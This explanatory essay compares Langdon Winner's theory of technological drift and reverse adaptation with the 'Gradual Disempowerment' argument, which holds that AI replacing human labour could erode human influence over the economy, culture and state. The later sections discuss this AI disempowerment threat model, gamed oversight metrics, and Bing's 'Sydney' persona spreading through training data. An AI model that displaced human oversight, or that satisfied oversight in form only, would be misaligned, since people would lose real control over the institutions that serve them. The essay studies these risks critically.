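# Langdon Winner's technological drift and arguments about gradual AI disempowerment

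## What did Langdon Winner mean by technological drift?

Technological drift is the American political theorist Langdon Winner's term for change that comes from many separate innovations whose combined results nobody anticipated, chose or directed. The term appears in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner's study of the recurring worry in modern political thought that technology has got out of human control. Winner's examples were supertankers, city noise, television and the snowmobile. Some recent writers on artificial intelligence describe a process that sounds much like it, in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any machine seizing power.

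Winner grew up in San Luis Obispo, California, and earned three degrees in political science at Berkeley, according to Resilience's biographical note, *Langdon Winner*. He traces the book to a speech on the steps of Berkeley's Sproul Hall in December 1964, in which the speaker told students to put their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop. But Winner felt some affection for the institutions under attack, and the book does not call for destroying anything. He says that whether he really thinks technology is out of control depends on which version of the claim the reader has in mind.

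### Between determinism and free choice

Winner begins with a contradiction in how scholars describe industrialisation. They tend to present it as a process with its own momentum, which displaces older ways of life and cannot be reversed. Yet they also insist that people choose their technology, and point to the industrialists who drove the process and to inventors such as James Watt. The political scientist David Apter expressed both views. He compared modernisation to the rock that Sisyphus must keep rolling uphill, but he defined being modern as seeing life in terms of alternatives and choices.

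The first of these two ways of talking leads to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines the shape of society. Winner says the strong form of this view rests on two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its social patterns, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. He thinks nobody can prove either, because climate, religion, markets and politics all act at the same time. A society's tools also reflect its traditions, so Japanese and Italian technologies for roughly the same job will differ.

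But Winner is almost as impatient with the opposite view, which he calls voluntarism. People inherit most of their technical surroundings, and a small number of designers and owners choose the rest for everyone. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis did decide to build supertankers, and engineers decided how to build them. But when a badly built one breaks up and the oil reaches the beaches, it makes little sense to say that "we" chose the ship, the conditions under which it sailed and the wreck, since, as Winner writes, "we do not remember having been consulted."

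### The snowmobile in Sevettijärvi

Winner's best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of northern Finland, as they began using snowmobiles in the 1960s. A schoolteacher brought the first one for fishing trips. Herders saw that it worked better than skis and dogsleds and bought their own. In *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology*, Helander-Renvall counts 60 snowmobiles in the northern herding districts by the winter of 1963–64 and 335 a couple of years later.

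Each household decided only whether a faster vehicle was worth the money, but the consequences went much further. Snowmobiles let the herders do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact. Tame reindeer went wild, and after that they could be corralled only by many snowmobiles working together. The herds shrank as fertility fell, possibly because the stampeding strained pregnant females. The machines also cost cash to buy and run. Many families sold animals to cover it and eventually left herding, either for wage labour or for unemployment, which the traditional culture had never known. People also came to need telephones, washing machines and chain saws, and whether a man could afford them depended largely on how well he had adapted to the snowmobile. A highly egalitarian community very quickly became hierarchical.

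Winner says the herders knew exactly what they were doing when they bought the machines, yet "they never knew what hit them." Nobody was offered faster roundups, wilder reindeer, fewer herders and more inequality as a single option to accept or refuse. Later buyers did not have even the option that the first buyers had. Helander-Renvall reports that once the leading herders worked by machine, herding on skis became harder for those who held out, and the social pressure to buy was enormous. Winner describes this difference as one between choices and adaptive responses to conditions that a new order has already created.

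Helander-Renvall's account also complicates the case. In Kaldoaivi, the district that adopted the snowmobile first, the wealthy and influential herders led the way, came to control herding, and had the means to make others follow. Open terrain, a repair garage, a bank willing to lend, and the herders' own knowledge of snow and animals all helped them. So some people benefited from the unchosen result, and some of them pushed for the change. This fits Winner's view, since he says that a few people make choices that bind the many, but the word "drift" tends to obscure it.

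Drift explains the first decade of the story better than it explains the whole half-century, because part of the later change was deliberate policy. According to Itkonen's *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi* (2018), every Skolt Sámi in Sevettijärvi lived at least partly from reindeer in 1951, but only a quarter did by 2002. Itkonen blames both the machines and the Finnish state. After 1995 the state began to concentrate ownership by denying subsidies to anyone with fewer than 80 animals, though about 85% of the local herders objected.

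### A story other people tell

Winner draws on the economist Robert Heilbroner's argument that technological determinism is a problem of one historical period, in which people have unleashed technical change but have only rudimentary means of guiding it. Winner suggests that "drift" may be the right word for that condition.

He then presents the idea as a story he has found in a wide range of contemporary writings. In this story, people develop many technologies, each with a narrow set of considerations in mind. The technologies interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated, and there are hardly any ways to regulate the outcome except in cases of extreme danger. People still use and control each device, but that is little comfort when the trouble lies in how all the devices combine. Winner calls this a "litany", which suggests that he has more to say about it.

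If Winner's account of drift is true, it is a problem for pluralism, the theory of American politics that runs from James Madison to Robert Dahl. Pluralists hold that people know their own interests, organise around them and fight other organised groups for scarce resources, so every interest has someone to defend it. Drift undermines the first assumption, because people cannot know or organise against an effect that nobody has noticed yet. By the time they notice, the effect may be irreversible, and they can ask only for compensation or a better share of the benefits. Winner calls the resulting politics "barndoor closure", after the farmer who shuts the barn door once the horses have gone. His examples are pollution and the loss of privacy to information technology.

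Late campaigns against a technology do sometimes win. Winner wishes well to the people who fight urban highways and dangerous insecticides, but he doubts that they address the underlying cause.

Winner also doubts the official remedy. Political scientists of the time proposed to repair pluralism by funding research into the impacts of new technologies, then using the findings to rouse the groups that stood to lose. In one report, a group that included the physicist Harvey Brooks and the economist Herbert Simon observed that no institution had the job of making the strongest case against a technological trend, and that this explained why everyone presumed such trends harmless. Winner mostly mocks the plan, as more funding and an alarm clock under the pillow, but he also has a serious objection. Social scientists already show that a technology has certain effects, then announce that mankind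 must decide what to do about it. More findings of that kind will not help people who have no settled idea of what it would mean to choose or control a technology. So he turns to the phrase on which the whole remedy depends, "unintended consequences."

### Not not intended

Winner argues that political thinkers have always known that actions have unpredictable effects, though writers on technology treated this unpredictability as a modern discovery. The Athenian lawgiver Solon wrote in the sixth century BC that "danger, for all, lies in all action." Machiavelli compared fortune to a river in flood, which a bold man may turn to his purposes without ever being sure of it. Hannah Arendt, the twentieth-century philosopher, developed the idea most fully. She argued that people act among others who react, so each deed sets off a chain of reactions with no natural end, and the deed's meaning becomes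 clear only afterwards. She thought scientists were now the people who started such chains, in nature as well as in society.

On its own, this point would leave the concept almost empty. If nobody can ever foresee all the results of an action, then drift is part of everything people do, and technology has no special role in it. Winner avoids this problem by pointing out that many of the harms people call "unintended consequences" were quite foreseeable. Cities got louder year by year, and someone could have measured the noise and limited it before it damaged anyone's health. He says much the same of pollution, congestion and unemployment. This raises the question of why nobody prevented these harms.

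Winner uses a double negative to describe unintended consequences, which he says "are not not intended." Nobody meant to cause the noise, for example, but nobody planned to avoid it either. He says that until recently, taking precautions when a new technology entered social life was virtually unheard of. Harms of this kind fall somewhere between accident and design, and they are central to his version of drift.

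The reason for the omission is that people welcome new technology partly because it will turn out to do things its makers never planned. Winner asks the reader to imagine a world in which every device did only the job its makers had in mind, which would be far more limited than this one. "Technology always does more than we intend," he writes, and people know this so well that they count on it. They hope for good surprises and accept bad ones in exchange. Demanding an account of what computers would mean for civilised life before anyone built them would have gone against the way modern societies normally proceed.

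Society therefore commits itself in advance to many results that nobody has foreseen, and calls them progress. Winner calls this a "voluntary determinism", which serves people "as long as we avoid demanding to know the outcomes too early." It is deterministic because the results arrive as surely as if someone had planned them, and voluntary because people choose not to look ahead. For example, he notes that children had been watching television for almost thirty years before researchers treated its effects on them as a proper question.

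The evidence for this advance acceptance comes mainly from the writings of experts and enthusiasts. A National Academy of Sciences report on assessing technology contains repeated assurances that it is not meant to curb or restrain technology, and Winner calls such assurances a ritual oath that every critic must swear. In *Technological Euphoria* (2005), Winner was still complaining that people who question technological choices are labelled backward-looking. These examples document a taboo among people who write about policy, but they are much weaker evidence about people like the herder who bought a snowmobile because the neighbours had one. Winner's use of "we" also creates a tension, because in the supertanker passage nobody consulted us, yet a few pages later we are committed to the drift. Both can be true only if being committed means little more than going along without asking.

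### What a defender of technology assessment can answer

The defender can reply that if someone could have foreseen the noise, as Winner concedes, then an office whose job is to foresee such things has useful work to do. And if affected groups organise late because they do not know what is coming, early findings would give them the information they lack.

Winner's prize lecture *The Democratic Shaping of Technology* (2021) describes how the United States tried technology assessment. Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, which supported hundreds of studies until the Republican majority elected in 1994 ended its funding. Winner is much warmer towards the idea in the lecture than in the book. He regrets the closure, notes that similar bodies have flourished in several European countries, and proposes reviving the office with a citizens' council, perhaps chosen by lot, in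 each of the 435 congressional districts. He says he had always sympathised with the office's purposes but wanted ordinary people to be included.

However, the history does not refute the 1977 doubts. By Winner's account, the office was never especially consequential. He remembers meetings where experts sat at the inner tables and observers, many from business, sat around them. The mood among the observers was that Congress should not limit anyone's plans to make money. An office can supply foresight, but this one had no power to make legislators act on what it found, and they eventually closed it. The defender's best reply is probably that this was a defeat in one country's politics, which other countries avoided, and that the remedy is a stronger office with public support, and Winner by then seems to agree.

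### Was Winner a determinist?

Many readers class Winner as a technological determinist. A University of Missouri–St. Louis teaching page, *Technological Determinism*, lists drift under that heading, and Luke Fernandez, writing to a mailing list on the history of computing, calls Winner's best-known essay a "soft determinist" account. The softer label has some basis. Winner says that nobody should reject determinism out of hand, and other parts of the book sound more deterministic than the pages on drift. These parts discuss what large technical systems demand of their surroundings and reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the available means.

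It is still wrong to read Winner as a strict determinist. He opens those pages by denying that technological change follows laws towards an inevitable end, and he sees currents of innovation moving in several directions towards highly uncertain destinations. Three years later, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he rejected what he called naive technological determinism. Dotson (2015) credits him with the first analysis of determinism's political implications, which does not require believing in determinism. In Winner's account, drift is both an actual process and a disposition to let that process run, and people can change a disposition. He invites readers to send him a list of technological changes that people truly chose, and promises to reply with a list in agreement. For years he also asked his students to give up, for a week, one technology they depended on and write down what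 they noticed, an exercise Nordmann describes in *Epistemological Luddism* (2021).

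## How, in Winner's account, do people lose the ability to steer large technical systems?

Drift, the first mechanism in *Autonomous Technology*, concerns the side effects of innovation. Even if Winner is right about drift, people could still change course once they saw where they had ended up. In later chapters, he explains why he doubts they would. He examines what technologies need in order to work, how the organisations that run them come to shape the goals they serve, and how little anyone understands the resulting systems.

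### What a technology requires

Winner uses "technological imperative" to mean that technologies are "structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments." He insists there is nothing occult about this. A car is useless without factories, repair shops, fuel and roads, so a society that wants cars has to provide those too. Some of the requirements are economic, and a new technique can create a shortage of something nobody lacked before, as heart transplants did with donor hearts.

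Winner's main illustration comes from the economic historian David Landes. Textile machines needed power, so manufacturers needed coal and steam engines. The engines and machines were made of iron, and making iron took more coal. Steam made factory cities possible, and their mills, water pipes and sewers took still more iron. People built railways and steamships to carry all these goods. The railways and steamships used more iron and fuel, and opened larger markets for the factories.

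For the Skolt herders, the reindeer that went wild were a side effect of the snowmobile, whereas cash and repairs were requirements.

Winner thinks the imperative also acquires moral force. Once people depend on electricity for the basic activities of life, anyone who opposes another power plant looks malicious or mad. Societies can also adjust before the technology arrives. Countries that set out to modernise studied the industrial nations and rebuilt their own institutions first, which Winner describes as the effects coming before the cause.

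Winner admits that this logic isn't unique to machines, since having a child also commits you to many further decisions. But his claim that society is "literally forced along paths" it did not select is too strong, because an imperative applies only to people who want to keep the thing that imposes it. Landes's chain does show that the more people build on something, the more they lose by giving it up.

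### Reverse adaptation

Winner uses "reverse adaptation" to mean adjusting ends to fit the available means, and he starts with individuals. People who work by standards of speed and efficiency begin to apply them everywhere, even to reading, where courses promised more words per minute. Multiple-choice tests measure only what a student can record by marking squares in pencil, and an official of the American college entrance examination reported that teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the test left it out. General wishes also turn into wishes for particular equipment, as when a desire to get around becomes a desire for a car. Winner remarks that he votes for the whole network of his electricity company, Consolidated Edison, whenever he switches on his typewriter.

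Winner argues that a large technical system, which for him includes the people as well as the equipment, depends on suppliers, customers and laws that its managers do not control. Any of these could disrupt the system, and so much money is tied up in it that the managers try to control them. Voters and customers also set the system's goals and may change them, so the managers have reason to influence those goals too. Winner describes five patterns of this behaviour.

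1. The system controls its markets. Winner takes this from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, whose examples include General Motors. A company can buy its suppliers, grow big enough to dictate prices, or sign long contracts that settle prices and quantities in advance, preferably with the state.
2. The system controls its regulators. Winner says nobody was surprised any longer to find Standard Oil spending millions to fight anti-pollution laws. He thinks public bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers are even better at this than companies.
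3. The system seeks a new mission. After NASA had put men on the moon, it proposed space shuttles, asteroid colonies and a new kind of short-hop aircraft. Winner says the underlying argument was always that nobody should break up the team.
4. The system shapes the needs it serves. Advertisers persuade people that they must have automatic garage door openers. Winner does not call such needs false, because people really feel them, but he denies that they arise independently of the companies that meet them.
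5. The system finds a crisis that justifies its growth. When Congress lost interest in new weapons, the Department of Defense could produce intelligence of a "gap" in exactly the area concerned, and outsiders rarely had the information to dispute it.

The patterns can combine. Power companies warned the public of an energy crisis while spending millions to advertise luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity. Winner calls this a double reverse adaptation.

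### Does it matter who is in charge?

Winner writes throughout as if systems had wants, saying that they seek, decide and discover. He says he is describing how the whole aggregate behaves, with human beings "fully present, acting, and thinking," and he warns elsewhere against talking about objects as if they were alive. One can restate all five patterns with managers and lobbyists as the actors without losing anything. But the patterns then look a lot like ordinary self-interest, and a Marxist would say they are simply the power of the ruling class.

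Winner anticipates this objection and replies that whoever takes control, whatever their class or beliefs, will take roughly the same steps, because they too will have to keep the electricity running and people employed. Without this claim, his theory would only describe lobbying. He thinks the history of revolutionary socialism supports it, since workers could take over the factories and still have to meet the factories' requirements. He thought China might be trying to avoid the Soviet outcome, but found the evidence inconclusive.

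It also leads him to disagree with Jacques Ellul, the French social theorist on whom he relies most. Ellul expected technology to lead to a single all-powerful state run by technicians. Winner replies that organisations strong enough to shape their own regulators would also be strong enough to resist a central plan. He expects power to be spread among many large systems whose needs the state tries to meet. This requires no secret elite, because an ordinary senator who cares about jobs and the electricity supply will support meeting those needs without being told to.

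Winner suggests testing his model by working out how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending fits it and how much fits the traditional model, in which people choose ends and then find tools. But he says that running such tests is not his purpose, so his evidence consists of examples he picked because they fit, and not all of them fit well. He cites the American supersonic airliner as a system in search of a mission, but Congress cut off its funding in 1971, six years before the book appeared.

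Winner's hypothesis is that if a system is important to society and a new purpose is crucial to the system's survival, people will support that purpose regardless of its real value. Cancelled projects can count against this hypothesis only if someone decides beforehand which projects are crucial. Otherwise, a defender could always reply that a cancelled project was not crucial, as they could about Boeing's cancelled airliner, since the company survived without it. Winner is more careful elsewhere, saying that the patterns are not universal but will become more important as large systems spread. To support that claim about a trend, he would need to count how often the patterns occur, which he declined to do.

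### Can small adjustments replace an overall view?

Even if managers had no influence over public goals, people would still need to understand the systems they were trying to steer, and Winner thinks they increasingly do not. Each specialist knows a small part of the technical world and takes the rest on faith. Computers make this worse by moving transactions that clerks once handled into circuits nobody sees. Winner considers whether systems theory or artificial intelligence might combine this partial knowledge into an understanding of the whole, and reports in 1977 that he has found no tool that does. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who had hoped that a general systems theory would reunite the sciences, complained that it had become one more specialty.

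The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that nobody needs to see the whole. He thought officials should make small changes to existing policy and consider only the choice in front of them. If one agency neglects some value, another agency usually has the job of defending it, and bargaining between them often protects society's values better than any attempt at a comprehensive plan.

Winner asks why this should produce harmony. He compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand and suggests there may be a malevolent hand as well. In the modern city, every technical system was supposed to improve something, but together they cause about as many problems as they solve. He also points out that Lindblom's argument depends on the pace of change, because Lindblom himself said that societies can safely absorb some changes only if they come slowly.

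Neither man settles the matter. Lindblom never claimed that every interest has a strong enough defender, and Winner's second pattern suggests that regulators, who are supposed to be the defenders, will fail in that role because the industries they regulate dominate them. But Lindblom could fairly ask what Winner would use instead of small steps. If nobody can understand the whole system, a grand plan is hardly safer, and a small mistake is usually easier to undo.

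Winner's best evidence that someone must oversee a system as a whole is a 1966 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses of the American bombing of North Vietnam. Intelligence staff counted the bridges and railway tracks that the bombers hit and assessed the war in the South separately. Nobody systematically checked whether the bombing was affecting the war in the South. The institute found that it had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the fighting at its current level. It then recommended an electronic barrier, to which the military would have to keep adding new equipment as the enemy learned to overcome it.

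### The German mobilisation of 1914

On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm ordered a general mobilisation, which started a plan for a rapid attack in the west. Winner takes the details from the historian Barbara Tuchman. A single army corps, one of forty, needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and another 140 trains for its supplies. Later that day the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the western advance. Moltke answered that "it cannot be done" because an army sent east instead would arrive as a mob without supplies.

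Winner notes that Tuchman had evidence that the plan could have been stopped, but says this was no comfort to the Kaiser. He gives that evidence too little attention. General von Staab, who ran the railway division, took Moltke's answer as an insult and wrote a book to refute it. According to Tuchman's summary, quoted in a discussion on Weapons and Warfare, Staab used charts to show that with notice on 1 August he could have moved four of the seven armies east by the 15th. Tsouras (2013) dates the book to 1925 and gives the figures as a million men in ten days.

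Staab had a reputation to defend, and another contributor to the Weapons and Warfare discussion says he argued in general terms, without using the details of the existing plan for an eastern deployment. A reviewer of Tuchman in American Heritage thought the Kaiser's hope was probably an illusion. The Past's *War Classics* accepts that the change was possible in theory and says Moltke's decision is still controversial. Staab's case was about sending the armies east, which is a different task from stopping them.

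If Staab was even roughly right, the Kaiser lost control because Moltke told him that nothing could be done and he had no way to check, not because of the trains themselves. The story is then weak evidence that technical systems cannot be stopped, but good evidence for Winner's point about complexity, because the Kaiser knew how to start the system but very little else about it.

### An excuse for everyone

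Complexity also makes it hard to say who is responsible for an action. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the trains that carried Jews to the death camps, told his judges that he had been a small cog. Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers said much the same after the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, and his superiors said that they could not know everything that happened in the field. Both closeness to the killing and distance from it were thus used as excuses. Winner concludes that large systems are "vast webs of extenuating circumstances," which give an excuse to anyone who works in them.

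Winner concedes that Eichmann's excuse did not persuade most of the world. He worries more about what people do before they have to make excuses, since a person who expects to answer for an act may hold back from it. His evidence is slight. He cites a retired general who noticed in war games that officers whose weapons killed at a distance were much readier to use enormous firepower, and he says he knows of no rigorous studies.

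Winner sees the same difficulty coming with computers. The artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky had argued that a programmer whose program develops in ways he cannot foresee does not deserve full credit for the results. Winner points out that such a programmer would not bear full responsibility for any damage either. He also expects little from teaching engineers ethics if they then work in organisations where nobody can tell who decided what.

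### The sociologists' objection

From the mid-1980s, a group of sociologists known as social constructivists began studying how particular technologies got their designs. They explain a design by the groups that argued over it, not by any logic of its own. For example, Wiebe Bijker described how people with different ideas of what a fluorescent lamp should be eventually settled on a high-intensity daylight lamp. Brey reports in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* that critics of determinism found the picture of technical change in books like Winner's empirically inadequate.

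Winner (1993), in *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, criticized the constructivists in turn. By Brey's summary, he complained that they studied how technologies begin but neglected their later effects on people, and that they considered the groups that took part in a design but overlooked those that were excluded. He also said they missed the deeper cultural causes of technical choices and the ways in which technology does have a momentum of its own, and refused to judge whether any of it was good or bad. *Anti anticonstructivism or laying the fears of a Langdon Winner to rest* (1994), a reply, described Winner's own position as the destructive one.

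Brey thinks most of these complaints show only that the constructivists chose a narrow subject. The exception is the complaint about deeper causes and momentum, because if Winner is right about that, negotiations between groups cannot fully explain technical change. Brey also finds that constructivists later paid more attention to excluded groups and social consequences. Bijker even accepted that an artefact becomes very hard to change once people have invested enough in it, and may then seem to determine how society develops.

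That is close to Winner's view. The case studies mostly cover the years when a design could still change, whereas he writes about systems that people installed decades ago and now depend on. The fluorescent lamp is therefore evidence against the idea that these systems had to take the form they did, which Winner does not believe either, but it does not refute the technological imperative. He says that modern technology is badly made, and that a different idea of political life would call for different machines. *Critical Constructivism* defends a mixed position of this kind, combining studies of particular designs with criticism of technological civilisation as a whole.

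Critics have undermined Winner's best-known example more, though it comes from the 1980 essay, not the book. Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges on Long Island to keep buses, and therefore poor and black New Yorkers, away from the beaches. Joerges concluded in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that the story is not true. The mechanisms in the book don't depend on the story, because none of them requires a designer with a secret purpose, but Joerges's conclusion is a reason to check Winner's other examples before relying on them.

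### Luddism as a way of finding out

At the end of the book, Winner lists the proposals readers will expect. Citizens should take part in design, and non-experts should be able to understand the systems that affect them. Technologies should be easy to alter and should not make people dependent. He believes in these proposals but suspects that making them is empty talk, because existing technologies already take up the space and the money, and nobody knows how to build the alternatives.

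So he proposes a method of inquiry he calls epistemological Luddism, in which people would disconnect a technology for a time to learn what it does for them and to them. He rules out sledgehammers and anything that puts lives at risk. A group might agree in advance to do without cars, television or telephones, record the discomfort as data, and then decide whether to take the device back and on what terms. The week Winner's students spent without a technology was a small version of this. Factories, schools and public agencies could disconnect some important link and study the confusion that followed. People could also stop repairing systems that are already failing. Nordmann compares the method to waking a sleepwalker, which fits Winner's claim that "somnambulism (rather than determinism)" characterises the politics of technology.

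The method might well teach people about their dependence, but it is much less useful against the other mechanisms. Winner lists water supplies, power and sewers among the things that society keeps propping up, and a city probably could not let those fail without endangering people. The managers who would have to agree to a disconnection often have the most to lose from it, and they could present the resulting confusion as another crisis that called for expansion. Someone who gives up a car while everyone else keeps driving is in much the same position as the last herders on skis. Winner expected readers to find the idea impractical, and the only epistemological Luddite he could think of was the social critic Paul Goodman, who was one only "on occasion."

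## Is gradual disempowerment by AI the same process?

Winner's plan to disconnect technologies for a while assumes that the systems depend on the people who disconnect. Managers learn how much they rely on a factory's workers when those workers walk out for a week. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider a future in which a walkout would change nothing, because AI systems do the work. They define gradual disempowerment as the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thought in all three. This could happen even if no system seeks power and each does exactly what its owner asked, whereas most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system that turns on its makers and suddenly seizes power.

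### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that large institutions serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, and that nothing guarantees this. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, choosing what to buy, striking or boycotting. People also have influence because institutions depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This second kind of influence is called implicit alignment, where alignment means the degree to which a system gives people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think it probably matters more than the deliberate kind but is harder to notice, because nobody has ever lived without it.

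Their example from the economy is coffee. People in rich countries can reliably buy it because farmers, drivers and baristas, most of them acting in their own interest, keep up the supply. Coffee drinkers can pay for it because they also do work that someone wants. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and companies lose their main reason to make what those people want.

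Earlier machines did not have this effect because each took over a narrow task, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. AI could take over the rest as well, including decisions about what to invest in and which suppliers to use. People's deliberate influence would then weaken too, since a strike has little force if the employer can use AI workers, as does a boycott by people with little money. Where institutions already reward something harmful, AI systems may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

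Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the state. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them educated and productive, and one that relies on human police and soldiers has to worry that they will refuse an order. The paper cites rentier states, whose governments depend on income such as oil revenue and tend to be more independent of their citizens.

An ideology that ruins its believers usually dies out when their community fails, but one that AI systems could pass to one another would not need healthy believers to survive. The closest thing to an early example is Sydney, the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, newspapers reported them, and the reports entered the training data of later models. Even another company's model would imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. The harm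 was reportedly small.

The rentier states are better evidence, but still inconclusive. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that elections can survive a large oil income. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so it isn't an example of the extreme case either, in which a state doesn't need its people's work. Slavery is harder to reconcile with the theory, because slave owners depended completely on the work of people whose interests they ignored. Being needed therefore gives people much influence only if they can refuse to work. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, because they also make a weaker claim, that a society which relies on people will eventually collapse if it cannot meet their basic needs.

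### Taxing AI to pay the unemployed

One reply is that governments could tax AI profits and give the money to people who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues use this proposal to show how fixing one system can weaken another.

Today most governments collect taxes from people who work, so they need those people to be productive and reasonably cooperative. Citizens have historically used that need to gain representation. Suppose AI takes over most work, and the government replaces citizens' lost wages with money from AI companies. Citizens may be as well off as before, but they now depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their earnings. A government that wanted to could stop paying its opponents, and they could not respond by withholding taxes or labour.

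Other remedies have the same problem. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect citizens, it gains power over how they understand the world. If citizens gain more direct power over the state, whoever shapes culture can use that culture to change what the state does. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore argues that the economy, culture and the state cannot be relied on to keep one another in check. Their influence on one another can help people or harm them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway governments and public attitudes.

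The redistribution example shows a weakness, but not that governments would exploit it. Many pensioners already live largely on state payments, and politicians court them because they vote. But their governments still depend on workers, most of whom expect to be pensioners one day, so the way pensioners are treated is weak evidence of what would happen in a country where hardly anyone works.

If all three systems stop serving people at once, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens. In the milder version, they live comfortably but have little say, and rapid economic growth hides the change. In the severe version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed them.

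### What Winner would recognise

Much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument resembles Winner's in *Autonomous Technology*, but they do not cite him, or Ellul or Galbraith, on whom he drew. They do cite an article on technological determinism by the political scientist Allan Dafoe.

In both accounts, people can lose control without anyone meaning harm, through choices that are sensible on their own terms, such as a herder buying a snowmobile or a firm automating its accounts department. In both, companies use their money to change the laws and tastes that are supposed to constrain them. Both also predict that people will keep formal control after they have lost real control. The newer paper describes a future in which politicians still pass the laws but rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Winner wrote that man is in principle always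 at the control panel, but that this principle was increasingly "hollow of any living substance."

Winner's remark about effects that come before their cause also has a counterpart with AI. If people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it and employers will stop paying for the training. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason to use AI.

Gradual disempowerment resembles drift in the strict sense less closely. Winner described many currents of innovation heading for uncertain destinations, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a single destination and say the loss would be global and permanent. A process with such a steady direction is closer to reverse adaptation. All five of Winner's patterns have some counterpart in the AI argument, but some match more closely than others.

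| Winner's pattern | Closest counterpart in Kulveit and colleagues | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling markets | Economy: AI systems choose investments and suppliers and recommend products to consumers | Partial, because Winner's companies still need human customers |
| Controlling regulators | State: AI companies oppose regulation to protect future profits | Close |
| Seeking a new mission | Economy: growth continues, but it goes into computing for purposes of no use to people | Loose |
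| Shaping needs | Culture: AI companions and highly engaging content change what people want | Close |
| Finding a crisis | State: governments adopt AI for fear of falling behind rivals | Partial, because Winner doubted such alarms and the newer paper treats the rivalry as real |

Winner has most to add on rivalry between states, which Kulveit and colleagues list among the forces that push governments towards AI and largely take at face value. He would ask who had announced that the country was falling behind, and whether outsiders could check the figures. A defence ministry or an AI company can gain a great deal if people believe there is a gap, whether or not it exists. If they exaggerate it, governments have more room to refuse AI than the argument suggests.

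### Are people a safeguard?

The two accounts differ on how much human participation helps. Winner described systems that escape direction even though people staff every part of them. He insisted that the problem of steering did not mean there was "no one at the wheel." Thousands of people worked for Standard Oil, the Pentagon and Consolidated Edison, but in his view their presence did not keep those organisations under public direction. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have stayed tolerable because people take part in them, and that the danger is in removing those people.

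If Winner is right, some remedies for gradual disempowerment would preserve people's jobs but not their influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation in key sectors. But an official who approves whatever an AI system recommends might well satisfy an oversight law. The Kaiser oversaw the mobilisation of 1914 in much the same sense, since he could not check what Moltke told him. Winner's view also makes the present a poor baseline for measuring disempowerment, because people cannot lose control of the electricity system to AI if they had already lost it by 1977.

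If Kulveit and colleagues are right, Winner gave too little attention to how much his systems still had to do for people. Most of his five patterns are attempts to manage a system's dependence on people. A company advertises garage door openers because it needs buyers, and it lobbies because voters could elect someone who would regulate it. Winner almost says this when he explains that a system seeks control because it relies on things outside its control. Few companies would bother to manipulate people who had no money, no useful skills and no effective vote. Reverse adaptation would then happen only while large systems still needed people, and an end to the advertising would be a bad sign because it would suggest that they no longer did.

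Winner discussed a related idea, that the human species was becoming obsolete. He thought it "ill founded," but he called human obsolescence in everyday work a very real possibility. He was thinking of people who struggle to keep up with changing techniques, not of an economy with nothing left for them to do.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a system's need for people can limit how badly it treats them even when they have no say in where it goes. Workers at a power company may have no say in whether it builds another plant, but the company still has to pay them and the state still needs them healthy enough to work. Winner's examples are good evidence that staffing an institution with people does not put the public in charge of it. But people remained in nearly all of these institutions, so the examples don't show what would happen if the people left.

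Winner hoped that a sleepwalking public might wake up. The newer argument adds a deadline, because the public would have to wake up while employers and governments still needed people.

### Measuring the loss

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing. For the economy, they propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much of the most widely consumed content is made by people. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand it.

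This looks a lot like the research into impacts that Winner mocked. He objected that findings are of little use without a settled idea of control, and "Gradual Disempowerment" comes close to conceding the point. It says that for many of these systems nobody has an outside reference point for judging alignment, and that it is unclear what it means for a large, complex system to serve individuals.

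But measures of who makes the decisions are more useful than another list of side effects, and Winner's theory needed them. He proposed a similar measure, a test on the federal budget, but then declined to run it.

His example of the college entrance examination that left out writing is a better warning. If regulators judged companies by the fraction of decisions that humans make, a company could score well by paying someone to sign each decision without reading it.

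Kulveit and colleagues expect direct limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Companies have more reason to evade a limit the more profit it costs them, and a country that limits AI on its own may fall behind others. So the researchers also look for ways to strengthen human influence, such as AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep pace with other AI systems.

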